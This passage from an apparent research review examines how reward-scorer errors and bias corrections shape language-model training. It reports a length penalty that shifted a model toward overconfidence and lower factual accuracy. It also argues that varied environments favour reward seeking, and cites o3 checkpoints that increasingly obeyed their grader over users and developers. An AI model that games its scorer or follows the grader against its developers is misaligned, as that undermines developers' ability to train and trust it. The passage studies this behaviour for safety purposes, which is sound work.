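More varied training problems reduce the effect of a scorer's error only if the error differs from one problem to the next. If the scorer overrates different things on different problems, the errors push the policy in different directions and partly cancel. The incomplete unit tests that Gupta and Joshi describe may have been harmless for this reason. But if a judge gives every agreeing answer an extra 0.2 points, each new prompt pushes the policy the same way, so adding prompts reinforces the error.

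Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method also depends on a reliable reward in the separating levels. Without one, their adversary could make matters worse, although they did not test this. If a faulty scorer awards a full point for a bad attempt even once, the best reward on record for that level becomes 1, so the estimated regret is high. The adversary then keeps choosing that level until the agent learns to earn the point the same way.

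Few experiments directly test which remedy works on which failure. The closest one here is by Wolf and colleagues, who compared a reward-model training set in which every prompt appeared exactly once with one in which some prompts repeated. Using each prompt once gave a slight advantage at moderate distances and otherwise made little difference. But this varied the reward model's prompts, not the policy's. A better test would plant a leak in some runs and a scoring error in others, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* did, and try every remedy on both.

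### A penalty that moved the problem

Even a remedy aimed at the right part can fail if it corrects only one feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens of response. They ran each of three settings with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
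|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

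A simplified calculation shows how a correction can do this. Suppose responses vary in length and confidence, with both normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The reward model gives 0.5 points per unit of length and 0.2 per unit of confidence. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying the starting distribution by $e^r$ moves the averages by the covariance matrix times these weights. Long answers tend to hedge, so let the correlation be −0.3. Then

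$$\text{confidence shift} = 0.2 + (-0.3)(0.5) = 0.05$$

Removing the reward for length changes the shift to 0.20. The reward model does not reward confidence any more than before, but the reward for length had been suppressing confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their experiment, that a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work things out.

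Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on the usual tests, which use a fixed set of responses, even if the tester knows the true reward. Their proof holds the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed and varies only the starting policy. Telling the outcomes apart requires training or best-of-n sampling with the corrected reward, then measuring the true reward and the other features of the resulting responses.

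One study examined 30 published works on reducing bias and found none with enough measurements to establish success. Twelve measured an improvement on the policy's own outputs but did not track the other features. The study also retested a published method that removes the link between score and length. Across all prompts, the average correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, four of the five reward models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the link to length was stronger than before.

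### Variety and the pursuit of reward

Adding varied training cases is the best-supported remedy for a spurious pattern, but it may also encourage a model to seek reward for its own sake. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking.

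Suppose training divides 1,000 updates equally among ten environments. A habit that earns reward in only one environment has 100 chances to be reinforced. Working out what the scorer rewards and producing it earns reward in all ten, so it has 1,000 chances. Adding environments therefore weakens every local shortcut but does not weaken this strategy.

The minimax method has the same problem. It needs levels where the wrong strategy earns less than the right one, but a policy that pursues the reward earns as much as possible on every level. In training, such a policy departs from what the designers want only where the scorer is wrong, and there the scorer rewards the departure. So no choice of inputs can train the tendency away while the scorer stays the same.

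In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. Changing the model's beliefs separates the two motives, which changing the maze or maths problem could not do.

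Neither work shows that variety has this effect in practice. The first only predicts it, and the second compares stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. Developers who diversify training to remove a shortcut could apply Højmark and colleagues' measurement before and after. If reward seeking has grown, they need to improve the scorer rather than add more environments.
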